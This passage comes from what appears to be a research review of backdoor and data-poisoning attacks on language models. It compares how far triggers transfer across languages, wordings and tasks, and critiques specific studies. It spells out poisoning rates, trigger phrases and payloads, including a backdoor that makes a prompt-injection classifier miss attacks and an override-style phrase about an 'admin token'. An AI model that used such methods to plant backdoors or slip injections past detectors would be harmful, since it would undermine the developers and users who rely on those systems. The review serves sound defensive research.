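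Script did matter when Gemma was poisoned in English and tested in Hindi. The ASR was 92.6% with the trigger "cf" in Latin letters and 0.4% with its Devanagari form. Beniwal and colleagues report that the two forms differed by less than 1% in ASR, but that is not true of Gemma's results in Hindi. The grids for the two forms are identical except in the Hindi column, which suggests that the researchers tested the same trained models and changed only the trigger's script in the Hindi sentences.

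### How stable the differences are

Beniwal and colleagues repeated the "cf" attack with 600 and 1,000 poisoned sentences, which are 2.5% and 4.2% of the data. The cells again give the ASR in the poisoned language, then the mean in the others:

| Share of all data poisoned | Gemma-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Aya-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 96.0 / 57.8 | 22.8 / 4.0 | 73.4 / 2.3 |
| 3.3% | 97.5 / 66.4 | 55.6 / 10.9 | 74.8 / 1.2 |
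| 4.2% | 89.2 / 13.8 | 88.0 / 8.6 | 74.6 / 0.9 |

Gemma's transfer rate fell from 66.4% to 13.8% when the researchers *added* 200 poisoned sentences. Most of the remaining transfer came from the backdoor planted in Portuguese, which still spread to the other languages at a mean rate of 69.7%. Backdoors planted in the other five languages spread at a mean rate of 2.6%.

One explanation is that heavier poisoning makes the language itself a better predictor of the toxic label. At a 4.2% poisoning rate, a quarter of the poisoned language's sentences carry a false label, including about half of its neutral ones. Aya's accuracy without the trigger fell by an average of 18 points in whichever language was poisoned and hardly changed in the others. The models had probably begun to treat the language as a sign of toxicity, with or without "cf". A rule that depends partly on the language would be less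 likely to spread to other languages. But Gemma also lost accuracy in Portuguese, and its Portuguese backdoor still spread.

Differences between training runs are at least as likely a cause. Gemma's accuracy in English was 64.8% without poisoning and 86.5% after training on poisoned English data. False labels should not improve a classifier by more than 20 points, so the runs probably differed in other ways. Beniwal and colleagues describe a search over the number of training epochs, the learning rate and other settings, but do not say which settings they used for each grid. They also give a single figure for each cell, without estimating how much it would vary if they trained the model again.

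Other triggers change the ranking of the models. With "Google" as the trigger and 4.2% of the data poisoned, mean transfer was 14.5% in Gemma, 15.0% in Llama and 0.8% in Aya. But with the Italian word "parola" as the trigger and 2.5% of the data poisoned, all in Portuguese, Aya's ASR was at least 97% in English, Spanish and German. Its accuracy on sentences without the trigger stayed normal, so a working backdoor had spread to those languages. At the two higher poisoning rates, the same attack's ASR never exceeded 40% in an unpoisoned language.

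Some of the apparent transfer in the study comes from classifiers that training had ruined. When Beniwal and colleagues poisoned Italian data with the German word "schuhe" ("shoes"), Gemma gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 82% of triggered sentences in every language. But its accuracy without the trigger was between 24% and 29%, about what random guessing among four labels would give. Gemma was equally inaccurate after the Spanish and Portuguese versions of this attack, and the published ASR of 45.6% for "schuhe" in Romance languages is the average of these three runs.

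The published version (November 2025) has the same 3.3% grids for "cf" as the preprint but adds misleading summary figures. Beniwal and colleagues state that cross-lingual transfer over all 13 triggers was 66.84% for Gemma, 54.26% for Llama and 41.41% for Aya. Each figure is the sum of three averages, one for each family of poisoned languages. Dividing by three gives about 22%, 18% and 14%. These averages still include results for the poisoned language itself, which accounts for nearly all of Aya's 14%.

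The finding that holds up after these checks is that the backdoor usually stayed in the language it was planted in when the model was Aya, but in Gemma, under some conditions, it spread to almost every language tested. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences between models to architecture and to the mix of languages in pretraining, based partly on an analysis of the models' internal representations. The three models differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which one caused the differences.

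### A replication that found no transfer

Li, Liu and colleagues report the broadest negative result. They tried to repeat He and colleagues' attack in smaller models (Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters, and Qwen3 with four billion). They used 2,000 instruction–response pairs each in English, Chinese and French, and altered 200 pairs in either English or Chinese, or 10% of that language's pairs.

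The payload was a mention of McDonald's. In one version of the attack, the researchers inserted it at a random point in the response. In the other, GPT-5.1 rewrote the response to include it naturally. The attack success rate was 0% in all 24 cross-lingual combinations of two poisoned languages, two methods, three models and two unpoisoned test languages, with 300 test inputs for each combination.

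The experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues may not have planted a backdoor, so it is poor evidence for their conclusion that transfer "fails entirely" in models of this size. They suggest that the models' multilingual ability is too weak to support transfer.

When English was poisoned, the three-billion-parameter Llama mentioned McDonald's in at most 1% of English responses, so its zero rates in Chinese and French are weak evidence that the backdoor stayed in English. Poisoning Chinese produced far higher rates in Chinese, so the zero rates in English and French are stronger evidence that the backdoor did not transfer.

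A more basic problem is that the description of the attack includes no trigger. The researchers describe how they changed the responses but not any word or sentence they added to the instructions, whereas He and colleagues added "I like this topic." If there was no trigger, the model could not have learned from the data which English questions should get a response that mentions McDonald's. Since nine out of ten English examples did not mention it, a model that generates likely responses would nearly always leave it out.

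Other experiments in the same survey fit this reading. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested AutoPoison, which alters responses without a trigger. With 10% of the data poisoned, their models mentioned McDonald's in 4.0% to 7.4% of responses. When they instead planted code meant to appear only in answers about Python, poisoning 1% of the data produced it in 64% to 72% of those answers. The rate of about 1% in English looks much more like the AutoPoison result.

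The scoring could also have hidden some transfer. The payload was an English phrase in the English attack and its Chinese equivalent in the Chinese attack. Li, Liu et al. do not say which wording counted in the other languages. If only the original phrase counted, a French response that recommended McDonald's in French would have been marked a failure. He et al. ran into this problem with Llama 3, which often translated the payload.

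Finally, the contrast with the original study is smaller than it seems. Li, Liu and colleagues compare their zero results with rates above 90%, but the original study got those rates from BLOOM with two languages poisoned or from GPT-4o. The closest match is BLOOM with one language poisoned and a brand name as the payload. Mean transfer there was only 2%, so a result near zero would have been unsurprising even with a working trigger.

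### Which examples would confine a backdoor

Most clean data in other languages cannot keep a backdoor from spreading to them. Suppose the poisoned data is in Spanish and the trigger is "cf". A clean German sentence without "cf" is equally consistent with a backdoor that works only in Spanish and one that works in every language. Only German sentences that contain "cf" and have the correct label would count against the broader backdoor. Poisoned datasets rarely include such sentences, because attackers tend to choose triggers that are rare in ordinary text.

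Some of the triggers that Beniwal and colleagues used are ordinary words. The Italian word "parola", for example, occurs between 250 and 300 times in the training data, presumably mostly in Italian sentences with correct labels. When the Portuguese data was poisoned with this trigger, Aya's ASR was 97.6% in English but 11.0% in Italian. Llama's was 42.0% in English and 4.8% in Italian. Clean uses of the word may have taught both models to ignore it in Italian.

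The Portuguese word "redes" ("networks") is about as common, but the backdoor it triggers still spread between languages. With Italian poisoned at 3.3%, Gemma reached an ASR of 92.8% in Portuguese, where the model should have seen many correctly labelled uses of the word. A few hundred clean uses of a trigger evidently don't guarantee that the backdoor stays in the poisoned language. Common words also did only slightly worse as triggers overall, with an average ASR of 16.6% compared with 19.3% for rare ones. Both averages include the poisoned language.

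### A language as the trigger

When the language itself is the trigger, an attacker does not have to stop a trigger word or sentence from working in other languages. In *BadLingual*, an ordinary question in German produces the payload, while the same question in English gets a normal answer. The payload is either a demeaning statement about people who speak the language or a fixed wrong answer. The attacker is a malicious provider who trains and releases the model, and so has far more control than someone who contributes data.

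In the basic version, the training data pairs questions in the trigger language with the payload and leaves the English examples clean. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack usually succeeded. On two classification tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 96% for all seven trigger languages and both models, and accuracy in English stayed within about one point of a clean model's. On question answering with four models of seven to nine billion parameters, the ASR was above 85% in most settings, though it fell as low as 25.5% for one model on school science questions.

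False activation was also rare, at 1.8% or less in 71 of the 72 question-answering settings. In the other setting, a DeepSeek model with German as the trigger produced the payload on 40.5% of clean inputs.

These results show that the models could separate the trigger language from English, but not that the backdoor was specific to that language, because the main tests of normal behaviour used only English. If German is the only other language in the training data, "respond this way to German" and "respond this way to anything but English" fit that data equally well. It is an open question whether Dutch or French speakers would also receive the payload. This matters because the central claim about the attack is that it can target one group of speakers.

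A second version of the attack was meant to work on any task. The researchers trained chat models on 100 everyday sentences in the trigger language, all paired with the payload, and on altered versions of such sentences. They included no clean English examples because they expected training in another language would not affect the models' behavior in English. That expectation largely held. After the German attack, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on six English tests fell from 81.2% to 79.9%. On the German versions of those tests, the payload appeared in 55.8% of responses.

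This result is surprising because always producing the payload would have fitted those training examples perfectly, yet the model learned something narrower. It shows that a behaviour can fail to spread to English even without clean English data in training. In GPT-4o, by contrast, refusals learned from data in a single language spread to all the others when training included no such clean data. But the two experiments differ in almost everything else, including the trigger. The payload in *BadLingual* also refers to speakers of the trigger language, which may have helped tie it to that language.

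### A mixture of languages as the trigger

In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used an even more specific trigger. Their backdoor activates when the passages of a text appear in particular languages in a particular order, such as Chinese, then English, then German. The wording doesn't matter, so no single word or sentence reveals the trigger.

A model trained on such texts could mistakenly learn to treat any Chinese or German text as a trigger. Zheng and colleagues therefore included clean texts in their two multilingual datasets, each written entirely in Chinese, English or German, to teach the model that none of these languages alone is enough to trigger the backdoor.

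The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2 on sentiment classification, review score prediction, and question answering. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 100% for all three models on the first two tasks and between 91% and 100% on question answering. On clean inputs, the poisoned models performed about as well as an unpoisoned model.

The most informative tests altered the trigger. When Zheng and colleagues retranslated the passages with a different system, which changed the words but kept the languages, Llama's ASR stayed at 100%. When they replaced one language with another, removed a language or swapped two, ASR fell to 0% on all three tasks.

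The model learned the exact sequence, although the training data did not require that precision. The clean examples ruled out single languages as triggers, but as Zheng and colleagues describe the data, it contained no clean texts with other mixtures, so "any text in several languages" would have fitted it just as well. A language model can therefore make the language of a text a strict condition for a behaviour. The backdoor in Aya may have stayed in the poisoned language because the model learned that language as part of the condition, even if it could recognise the trigger in other languages.

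### Comparing the conflicting results

Gemma was highly susceptible in both large comparisons, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were less so. One comparison poisoned two languages with translated triggers, and the other poisoned one language with a fixed string. This agreement makes it more likely that something about Gemma favours transfer, although the drop at 4.2% shows that the tendency depends on the training run or the amount of poison.

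Multilingual ability alone does not determine how far a backdoor spreads across languages, at least when the trigger is a fixed string in a classification task. Aya was built for use in many languages, and without poisoning it was the most accurate of the three toxicity classifiers, averaging 79% over the six languages against 78% for Llama and 59% for Gemma. Yet it did not spread the backdoor furthest. Transfer did rise from the smallest BLOOM to the largest, and from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, which suggests that ability helps.

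The task may matter too. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested systems built only to translate. They poisoned the data for a language pair with little training text, and the backdoor partly transferred to pairs with plenty of it, reaching an average ASR of 20% there with less than 0.01% poisoned data.

The table sets out which studies vary each factor and what else could explain their results.

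| Possible explanation | Evidence | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Beniwal and colleagues trained three models on the same data, and mean transfer ranged from 1% to 66%. He and colleagues also found large differences between model families. | The models differ in architecture and pretraining data, and probably in training settings. The ranking changes with the trigger and the poisoning rate. |
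| Model size | He and colleagues found more transfer in larger BLOOM models. | This covers one model family with two languages poisoned. The small models tested by Li, Liu and colleagues add little, because the attack had no stated trigger and barely worked in English. |
| Trigger type | In Gemma, "cf" in Latin letters crossed into Hindi and the Devanagari form did not. | None of these studies compares a fixed string with a translated trigger in the same model and task. |
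| Task and payload | In BLOOM, refusals spread further than a brand name. Wang and colleagues found partial transfer in translation. | The classification, translation and open-ended experiments use different models and triggers. |
| Number of poisoned languages | In BLOOM, adding a second language raised transfer sharply. | The success rates that Beniwal and colleagues and Li, Liu and colleagues report all come from models with one poisoned language. |
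| Clean data in other languages | The two versions of *BadLingual* left English largely unaffected, with and without clean English examples. GPT-4o had no such examples and the backdoor spread. | No study adds or removes this data while holding the rest fixed. Zheng and colleagues included clean single-language texts but did not test the attack without them. |

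## Does the trigger have to be worded as it was in training?

The trigger usually doesn't have to be worded as it was in training, but how far the wording can change varies widely. In GPT-4o, paraphrases of a trigger sentence worked almost as well as the sentence itself. In a much smaller classifier, a backdoor planted with one citation was also triggered by other citations with the same abbreviation, but mostly not by similar ones without it. This matters for transfer between languages because translating a trigger keeps its meaning but changes nearly all of its words.

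### A rule about words or a rule about meaning

Suppose again that the poisoned examples all contain the sentence "It is raining in Lisbon." The model may learn to link the payload to some or all of those words, or it may link the payload to any text that expresses the same idea.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes "syntactic" triggers, such as rare words, from "semantic" triggers, such as a topic. Those terms describe what the attacker chose, which may differ from what the model learned. A model poisoned with one sentence might learn to respond to its meaning, and a model poisoned with a topic might learn to respond to a word that is common in texts about it.

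The two hypotheses make different predictions for inputs that keep the meaning and change the words, or the reverse:

| Test input | If the model learned a string | If the model learned a meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon is having a wet day." | No payload, unless "Lisbon" is enough | Payload |
| "Es regnet in Lissabon." | No payload | Payload |
| "Lisbon" | Payload, if the model relies on that word | No payload |
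| "It is not raining in Lisbon." | Probably the payload, since most of the words remain | No payload |

A paraphrase test alone is weak evidence that a backdoor responds to the trigger's meaning rather than its wording, because paraphrases often keep a key word. The evidence is much stronger when researchers also test inputs that keep the words but change the meaning, though few studies do both.

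### Paraphrases, names and topics

He et al. tested paraphrasing as a possible defence, since rewording every prompt before the model sees it might remove the trigger. They replaced "I like this topic." with four alternatives: "This topic really interests me.", "I'm really passionate about this topic.", "This topic captures my attention." and "I'm intrigued by this topic." They also translated the alternatives into the test languages. The average attack success rate in the poisoned GPT-4o stayed above 95%. They conclude that the attack works on the model's representation of meaning.

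GPT-4o did not need the exact sentence, but the test doesn't show how much of its meaning mattered. All four paraphrases mention "this topic" and express interest in it. He and colleagues did not try "I find this topic dull", or an unrelated remark such as "Thanks for your help." In the training data, only the poisoned prompts had a comment added at the end, so a rule such as "refuse when the user adds a personal comment" would have fitted that data about as well as a rule about liking the topic.

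He et al. also used two triggers that require no added sentence. For the first, they translated about 1,000 prompts that mention Barack Obama into French or Chinese and paired them with refusals. They mixed these with 4,000 clean examples in the same language, fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on the mixture, and then tested the models in languages with different scripts. For the second, they did the same with instructions based on sports news. They report near-perfect attack success rates for both triggers in all the languages they tested.

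The model must have connected different written forms of the name, which is good evidence that it did not learn a rule about characters. The rule it learned for the sports topic is less certain. The poisoned examples all came from news stories, while the clean examples apparently came from a general instruction dataset, so "refuse requests about news" would separate them as well as "refuse requests about sport". Tests on political or business news could distinguish the two rules, but He and colleagues do not report any.

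They also planted the sports trigger in BLOOM, with Spanish and Indonesian as the poisoned languages. For the hate phrase, the topic spread much further than the sentence had, especially to languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining data:

| Test language | "I like this topic." (%) | Sports topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 98.5 |
| Korean | 2.0 | 45.0 |
| Thai | 0.5 | 37.5 |
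| Russian | 46.8 | 57.0 |
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 100.0 | 9.0 |

Over the ten unpoisoned languages, the mean ASR was 80.1% for the topic trigger and 53.9% for the sentence trigger, possibly because a sports story offers many clues, including names and scores that look similar in several languages. A model with poor German could therefore miss the meaning of one short sentence but still recognise a football report.

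The 9.0% figure for Indonesian is strange, because the model saw poisoned Indonesian examples in training. He and colleagues do not explain it. When the payload was a refusal in the language of the prompt, the same topic reached 92.5% in Indonesian, so BLOOM could evidently recognise Indonesian sports stories. The low figure may be a misprint or the result of a failed training run. In either case, it is not evidence that the topic works better in German than in a language the attacker poisoned.

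The refusal results also help to distinguish a failure to recognise the trigger from a failure to produce the payload. On Japanese sports prompts, BLOOM produced the English hate phrase 98.5% of the time but a Japanese refusal only 2.5% of the time. If the hate phrase rate reflects a working trigger, the refusal rate is low because BLOOM could not or did not write the refusal in Japanese. A low ASR for one payload can therefore make a trigger look narrower than it is.

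### The same English sentence in every language

He and colleagues also compared translated triggers with a fixed one in BLOOM, again poisoning the Spanish and Indonesian training data. The fixed trigger was "I like this topic.", which stayed in English whatever the language of the prompt. With translated triggers, the mean attack success rate over twelve languages was 61.6% for the hate phrase, 74.7% for English refusals and 58.5% for the brand name. With the fixed trigger, it rose above 95% for all three.

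The difference shows how much of the attack's failure came from translation. With the English sentence, the mean ASR for the hate phrase was so high that the ASR in German must have been at least 40%, even if it was 100% in the other eleven languages. BLOOM could therefore produce the payload in response to German prompts, which supports the view that it had failed to connect the German sentence with its translations.

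The fixed string worked less well when the refusal had to match the language of the prompt. Only about 10% of test prompts received a refusal in their own language. Most received one in Spanish or Indonesian, the languages of the poisoned examples, so the trigger itself still worked. Perhaps a fixed string lets the model associate the trigger with particular Spanish and Indonesian phrases, while translated triggers encourage it to associate them with refusing more generally.

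He and colleagues add that translated triggers led to refusals in the right language on over 90% of test prompts. This doesn't match their results by language, which average 57.4%, so they may mean that 90% of the *refusals* were in the right language. In BLOOM, a fixed string works in more languages, but a translated trigger gives the attacker more control over the language of the response.

### One citation in a small classifier

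In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested many more variants of a trigger and found a much narrower rule. Lelle trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The adapted model labeled user prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override an AI system's instructions.

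The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", placed before the prompt. RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are numbered documents that describe how the internet works. Lelle added between 3 and 50 injection prompts with this citation, all labelled harmless, to 546 clean examples. A successful attack therefore made the classifier miss an injection.

Lelle then put 42 different phrases before injection prompts from the test set. Some were other RFC citations. Others cited ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST, which are also sources of technical or security standards, in the same form. The table gives the percentage of injections that the classifier labelled harmless, by the number of poisoned examples:

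| Phrase before the prompt | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20 | 43 | 98 | 100 |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 16 | 26 | 92 | 96 |
| An RFC without a section number | 11 | 20 | 81 | 90 |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST, with a section number | 8 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
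| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST, without a section number | 6 | 3 | 16 | 18 |
| A section number alone | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Random rare phrases | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An unpoisoned classifier scored zero in all these categories. With 50 poisoned examples, the backdoored classifier was still 95% accurate on ordinary test inputs.

At 50 examples, the backdoor depended mostly on the abbreviation "RFC". Changing the document number or removing the section number had little effect, and the trigger also worked in lower case, so the classifier did not require the full string. Replacing the RFC with a citation from another standards body reduced the ASR from 96% to 17%, which indicates that the classifier had not learned to respond to citations of technical standards in general.

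Lelle describes this as generalisation at the level of tokens, the words or pieces of words into which a model divides text. The results fit this description, but they also fit a narrow rule about meaning, such as "the user cites an internet standard". The categories do not include the spelled-out name "Request for Comments 8472", which would keep the reference but change the string. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the rule was narrow than that it was about a string.

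The classifier also responded to other citations, but less strongly. It missed 35% to 38% of injections when they included "As per ISO 27001 Annex A", far more than with a random phrase. A trigger can thus work nearly always at or near its trained wording, and some of the time with wording further from it.

### How the rule widened with more poisoned examples

The backdoor became stronger and broader as Lelle added poisoned examples. With 20 examples, other RFC citations with section numbers worked about half as often as the exact trigger. With 25 they worked 92% as often, and with 50, 96%. Lelle suggests that the model at first nearly memorises the phrase and later reorganises around the more compact feature "RFC".

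A simpler possible explanation is that another RFC citation always pushes the classifier towards "harmless" slightly less than the exact trigger does. A weak backdoor might then change the label only for the exact trigger, while a strong one would change it for both. The measured range of triggers would grow even if the model had learned the same feature throughout.

The trend is also uneven. At 15 examples, other RFC citations worked 64% as often as the exact trigger, a higher ratio than at 20. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Lelle found large differences between runs with similar numbers of poisoned examples. The clearest change is between 20 and 25 examples, when the attack became reliable.

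Adding poisoned examples did not make the rule broader in every respect. Between 25 and 50 examples, the ASR for citations of the other standards bodies stayed below about 20%. In Gemma, increasing the poisoned data reduced transfer between languages. Adding examples strengthens whatever rule the model is learning, but that rule may depend on the language, on one word or on something else.

### The same data, but a different word

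Lelle repeated the attack on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, using the same trigger and 25 poisoned examples. Two of the three training runs produced a strong backdoor. But in those two models, other RFC citations with section numbers activated the backdoor only 21% to 26% of the time, less often than citations of ISO and the other bodies did.

The explanation turned out to be the first word of the trigger, "per". Lelle sorted the test phrases by how they began:

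| Beginning of the phrase | First strong backdoor (%) | Second strong backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case "per" | 95.7 | 89.4 |
| "perfunctory" | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| Upper-case "PER" | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Anything else | 9.9 | 6.0 |

"Perfunctory effervescent loquacity" was meant to be a meaningless control phrase, but it activated the backdoor because Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" into tokens that start with the same "per" as the trigger. Putting the whole trigger in upper case kept its meaning but almost never activated the backdoor.

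This is the strongest evidence that the backdoor follows a rule about strings. A citation of an internet standard and the word "perfunctory" have no plausible meaning in common that the same citation in capitals lacks. It also shows that a backdoor can depend on a detail its author did not think important. Someone who knew the full trigger and tested it on Qwen could easily misjudge which inputs would activate the backdoor in Llama.

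Both models had seen the same poisoned examples, so those examples did not determine which part of the trigger mattered. They fit both "refuse to flag prompts with an RFC citation" and "refuse to flag prompts that start with *per*". Lelle does not know why the models settled on different words. Their tokenisers differ, and the words may also differ in frequency between their pretraining data.

### Fragments and near matches

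If one word can carry a backdoor, part of a trigger may be enough to activate it. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues tested this with the name "James Bond" in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). They inserted the name into 150 training examples for sentiment and toxicity classification and changed the labels, then tested the model on classification tasks it had not seen in training.

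In Llama 3.2 3B, the full name "James Bond" had an attack success rate (ASR) of 86.8%, compared with 42.7% for "James" alone and 40.8% for "Bond" alone. The model also gave the attacker's label on about 20% of inputs with an untrained name. Above that baseline, each half of the trigger added a little over 20 percentage points, while the full name added about 67, more than the two halves combined.

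Word order also mattered. "Bond James" worked much less often than "James Bond", so the model had learned more than a list of trigger words. But changing one word did not always disable the trigger, and both "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" kept some of its effect. Similar meaning could explain the first result, because "Jim" is a form of "James", but it does not easily explain the second, because "Bind" resembles "Bond" mainly in spelling. Microsoft researchers have also found that fragments of a trigger can activate a backdoor.

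Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar partial effect for longer instructions. Saxena trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on harmful medical advice, using prompts that ended with a request to respond only within "start" and "end" tags. The model then showed harmful behaviour in its answers to general questions unrelated to medicine. This happened in 21.8% of responses with the original request, in 11.2% and 10.0% with two paraphrases, and in less than 0.2% with no such request.

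In another experiment, Saxena trained the model to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". The payload rate was 17.5% with that wording and between 15.0% and 23.8% with three variants, such as "it quacks like a duck". Saxena concludes that the model responds to meaning, but the variants all contain "duck", just as the paraphrases of the first request all name the same tags. Without a test such as "it looks like a goose", the results fit equally well with the model responding to those particular words.

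The duck model was trained only on harmful examples, all with the trigger, yet its payload rate without the trigger was near zero. As in the second version of *BadLingual*, the payload depended on the trigger even though training included no clean examples, but the duck model also produced the payload when the trigger's wording changed.

The model's weights provide another kind of evidence. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed the early layers' response to each token and compared this with ordinary fine-tuned models. For all 14 standard backdoors in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" in "Quartz ledger:". Khilar had also trained the models on decoys, which were phrases that shared some of the trigger's words but were paired with normal responses.

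This shows that planting a backdoor can leave a trace specific to one token, but not that the backdoor responds only to that token. When Khilar restored all the weights used in the measurement to their original values, the ASR was still 97%, so the trace is not the backdoor's main mechanism. Khilar thinks that close variants of a trigger probably work too, and so calls the recovered token "trigger-equivalent".

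### Prompts that became triggers by accident

The same question arises when developers accidentally teach a model to depend on a prompt. Developers can use inoculation prompting when their training data shows both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. During training, they add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They remove this instruction before deployment, hoping that the behaviour will disappear with it. The instruction can then act as a backdoor trigger if it appears again.

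Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, examined which other system prompts would bring the unwanted behaviour back. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on responses in French and in capital letters, and wanted it to learn only the French. The instruction during training was "You write every response in ALL CAPS." They later tested prompts of four kinds:

| Relation to the training instruction | Example |
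|---|---|
| Negated | "You do not write every response in ALL CAPS." |
| Same structure, different content | "You write every response in bold." |
| Shared keyword, harmless meaning | "You are a typographer who debates when uppercase letters improve readability." |
| Same subject area | "You write advertising slogans and bold marketing copy." |

Similar tests used two models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. With the three experiments combined, all four kinds of prompt brought back unwanted behaviour more often than neutral prompts did. Neither simple hypothesis explains this well. A negated instruction keeps the words but reverses the meaning, so its effect suggests that the models respond to the words or the general subject. The effect of a prompt about advertising, which shares few words with the instruction, suggests a broader association.

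Riché and colleagues chose these three experiments because inoculation prompting had created unexpected triggers in them, so the results do not show how often it does so. They also found similar triggers in an experiment on financial advice, but no clear new ones in another where the unwanted behaviour was a poetic style.

Some prompts encourage the behaviour in any model. A prompt about typography may lead to more capital letters without any backdoor. Riché and colleagues therefore define a corrected measure of a trigger's strength. Let T(*p*) be how often the trained model shows the behaviour with prompt *p*, and B(*p*) how often the original model does. With *n* as a neutral prompt:

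strength(*p*) = [T(*p*) − T(*n*)] − [B(*p*) − B(*n*)]

Suppose the trained model uses capital letters in 30% of responses with the typography prompt and 5% with a neutral one, while the original model does so in 10% and 5%. The strength is then (30 − 5) − (10 − 5) = 20 percentage points. Riché and colleagues report the uncorrected rates in their main results and ask readers to compare them with the original model's.

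The correction is especially important for paraphrases. "You reply to every message using only capital letters" is a direct request for the behaviour, and such requests worked after every training method tested. That is ordinary instruction following, so it is weak evidence of how broad a trigger is. "I like this topic." is a better test because its paraphrases don't request a refusal.

The study's method replaces the instruction with an adapter trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. Developers attach the adapter during training and remove it afterwards. In its basic form, this method created none of the unexpected triggers in the three main experiments, because the training data contained no special prompt whose wording the model could associate with the behaviour. Two more flexible versions of the adapter left some triggers, but they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

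### What decides how broad a trigger is

**Model size** affects how much poisoned data an attacker needs, but there is little evidence that larger models respond to a broader range of phrases. Lelle repeated the RFC attack on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. With 15 poisoned examples, the mean ASR was 96%, compared with 31% for the smaller version. With 50, the backdoor was strong in both models, and they responded to related phrases at almost the same rate. Across 20 test phrases, five of them RFC citations, the mean ASR was 29.0% in the larger model and 28.9% in the smaller one.

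Each result comes from a single run, and equal means could hide differences between individual phrases. Even so, the results make it risky to attribute the broad triggers in GPT-4o to its size alone. GPT-4o also differs from the small models in its training, its multilingual ability and the trigger that He and colleagues gave it. Qwen and Llama show that two small models can learn very different rules from the same trigger.

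The choice of trigger phrase matters within a single model. Lelle trained the smaller Qwen on a second phrase, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", again with 25 poisoned examples. The mean attack success rate was 79%, and phrases from the other categories worked at most 3% of the time. In one of the three runs, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time. Replacing "authorized" with "approved", or "A7X" with "A7Z", lowered this only to 78%, but putting the phrase in all capitals lowered it to 42%.

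Lelle suggests that the model can rely on a single rare word such as "RFC", but has to use several words from a phrase made of common ones. This is plausible, but the two triggers also differ in length and subject. Each variant changed only one part of the second phrase, so the results show that neither "authorized" nor "A7X" was essential, but not which of the remaining words would have been enough.

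**Variety among the poisoned examples** can increase the range of wordings that activate a backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained some models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers, chosen by how close their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model) were to those of "James Bond". The ASR for "James" alone was 42.7% with no additional triggers, 70.9% with close ones such as "Jim Bar", and 43.0% with more distant ones.

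The comparison with distant triggers makes it unlikely that the larger amount of poisoned data caused the increase. Training on similar triggers seems to have led the model to respond to a feature they shared. This may also explain why poisoning a second language had such a large effect in BLOOM.

Clean examples that pair parts of a trigger with normal responses can make the trigger narrower, so that fragments of it no longer activate the backdoor. Khilar's decoys had this form, though Khilar included them to make the test of the recovery method stricter. An attacker may want a narrow trigger because accidental activation could reveal the backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes composite attacks that place several keys in different parts of a prompt and activate only when all of them are present.

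The effect of **the task** is the hardest to isolate, because none of these experiments tests the same trigger and variants in one model on both classification and text generation. Lelle's classifier had two possible answers, so even a related phrase with a modest effect could change the result. GPT-4o had to write a whole refusal, often in a language with no poisoned examples, yet its trigger still worked after more changes. BLOOM's results for Japanese sports prompts do show that the payload matters even when the model and trigger stay the same.

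## Does a backdoor survive a change of prompt format or task?

A backdoor often survives when the trigger stays the same and the text around it changes. Backdoors planted in one English classification task have also worked on other tasks, and a backdoor in GPT-4o worked almost every time on prompts from a new dataset. Other changes have weakened backdoors. Moving the trigger cut one attack's success rate from 66% to 18%, and adding a few correctly answered examples to the prompt halved another's. Controlled tests of whether backdoors survive a new chat template are hard to find.

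### What can change around the trigger

Suppose again that the trigger is the sentence about rain in Lisbon, and that every poisoned example is a single English question with this sentence at the end. At least six things could be different after release:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Position of the trigger | The sentence comes before the question. |
| Chat template | Different markers separate the user's text from the response. |
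| System prompt | The developer adds "You are a travel agent." |
| Number of turns | The sentence appears in the fifth message of a conversation. |
| Source of the requests | The questions come from customers' emails. |
| Task | The model has to summarise a text that contains the sentence. |

A chat template formats a conversation as a single string of text, with markers where each speaker's turn begins. If all the training examples share a template, the data contain no evidence about whether the backdoor should depend on it. But the template helps predict the payload if the poisoned examples all use one template while the clean examples use several, as language did in BLOOM's training data.

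### From film reviews to logical entailment

The early evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, whose attacker rewrites only the task instructions. They poisoned 1% of each of four English datasets, or between 32 and 77 examples, all with the same label. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, then gave that label to most test inputs that came with the poisoned instruction:

| Poisoned dataset | Attacker's label | ASR (%) |
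|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Positive | 99.3 |
| Forum posts | Hateful | 94.5 |
| Tweets | Anger | 88.5 |
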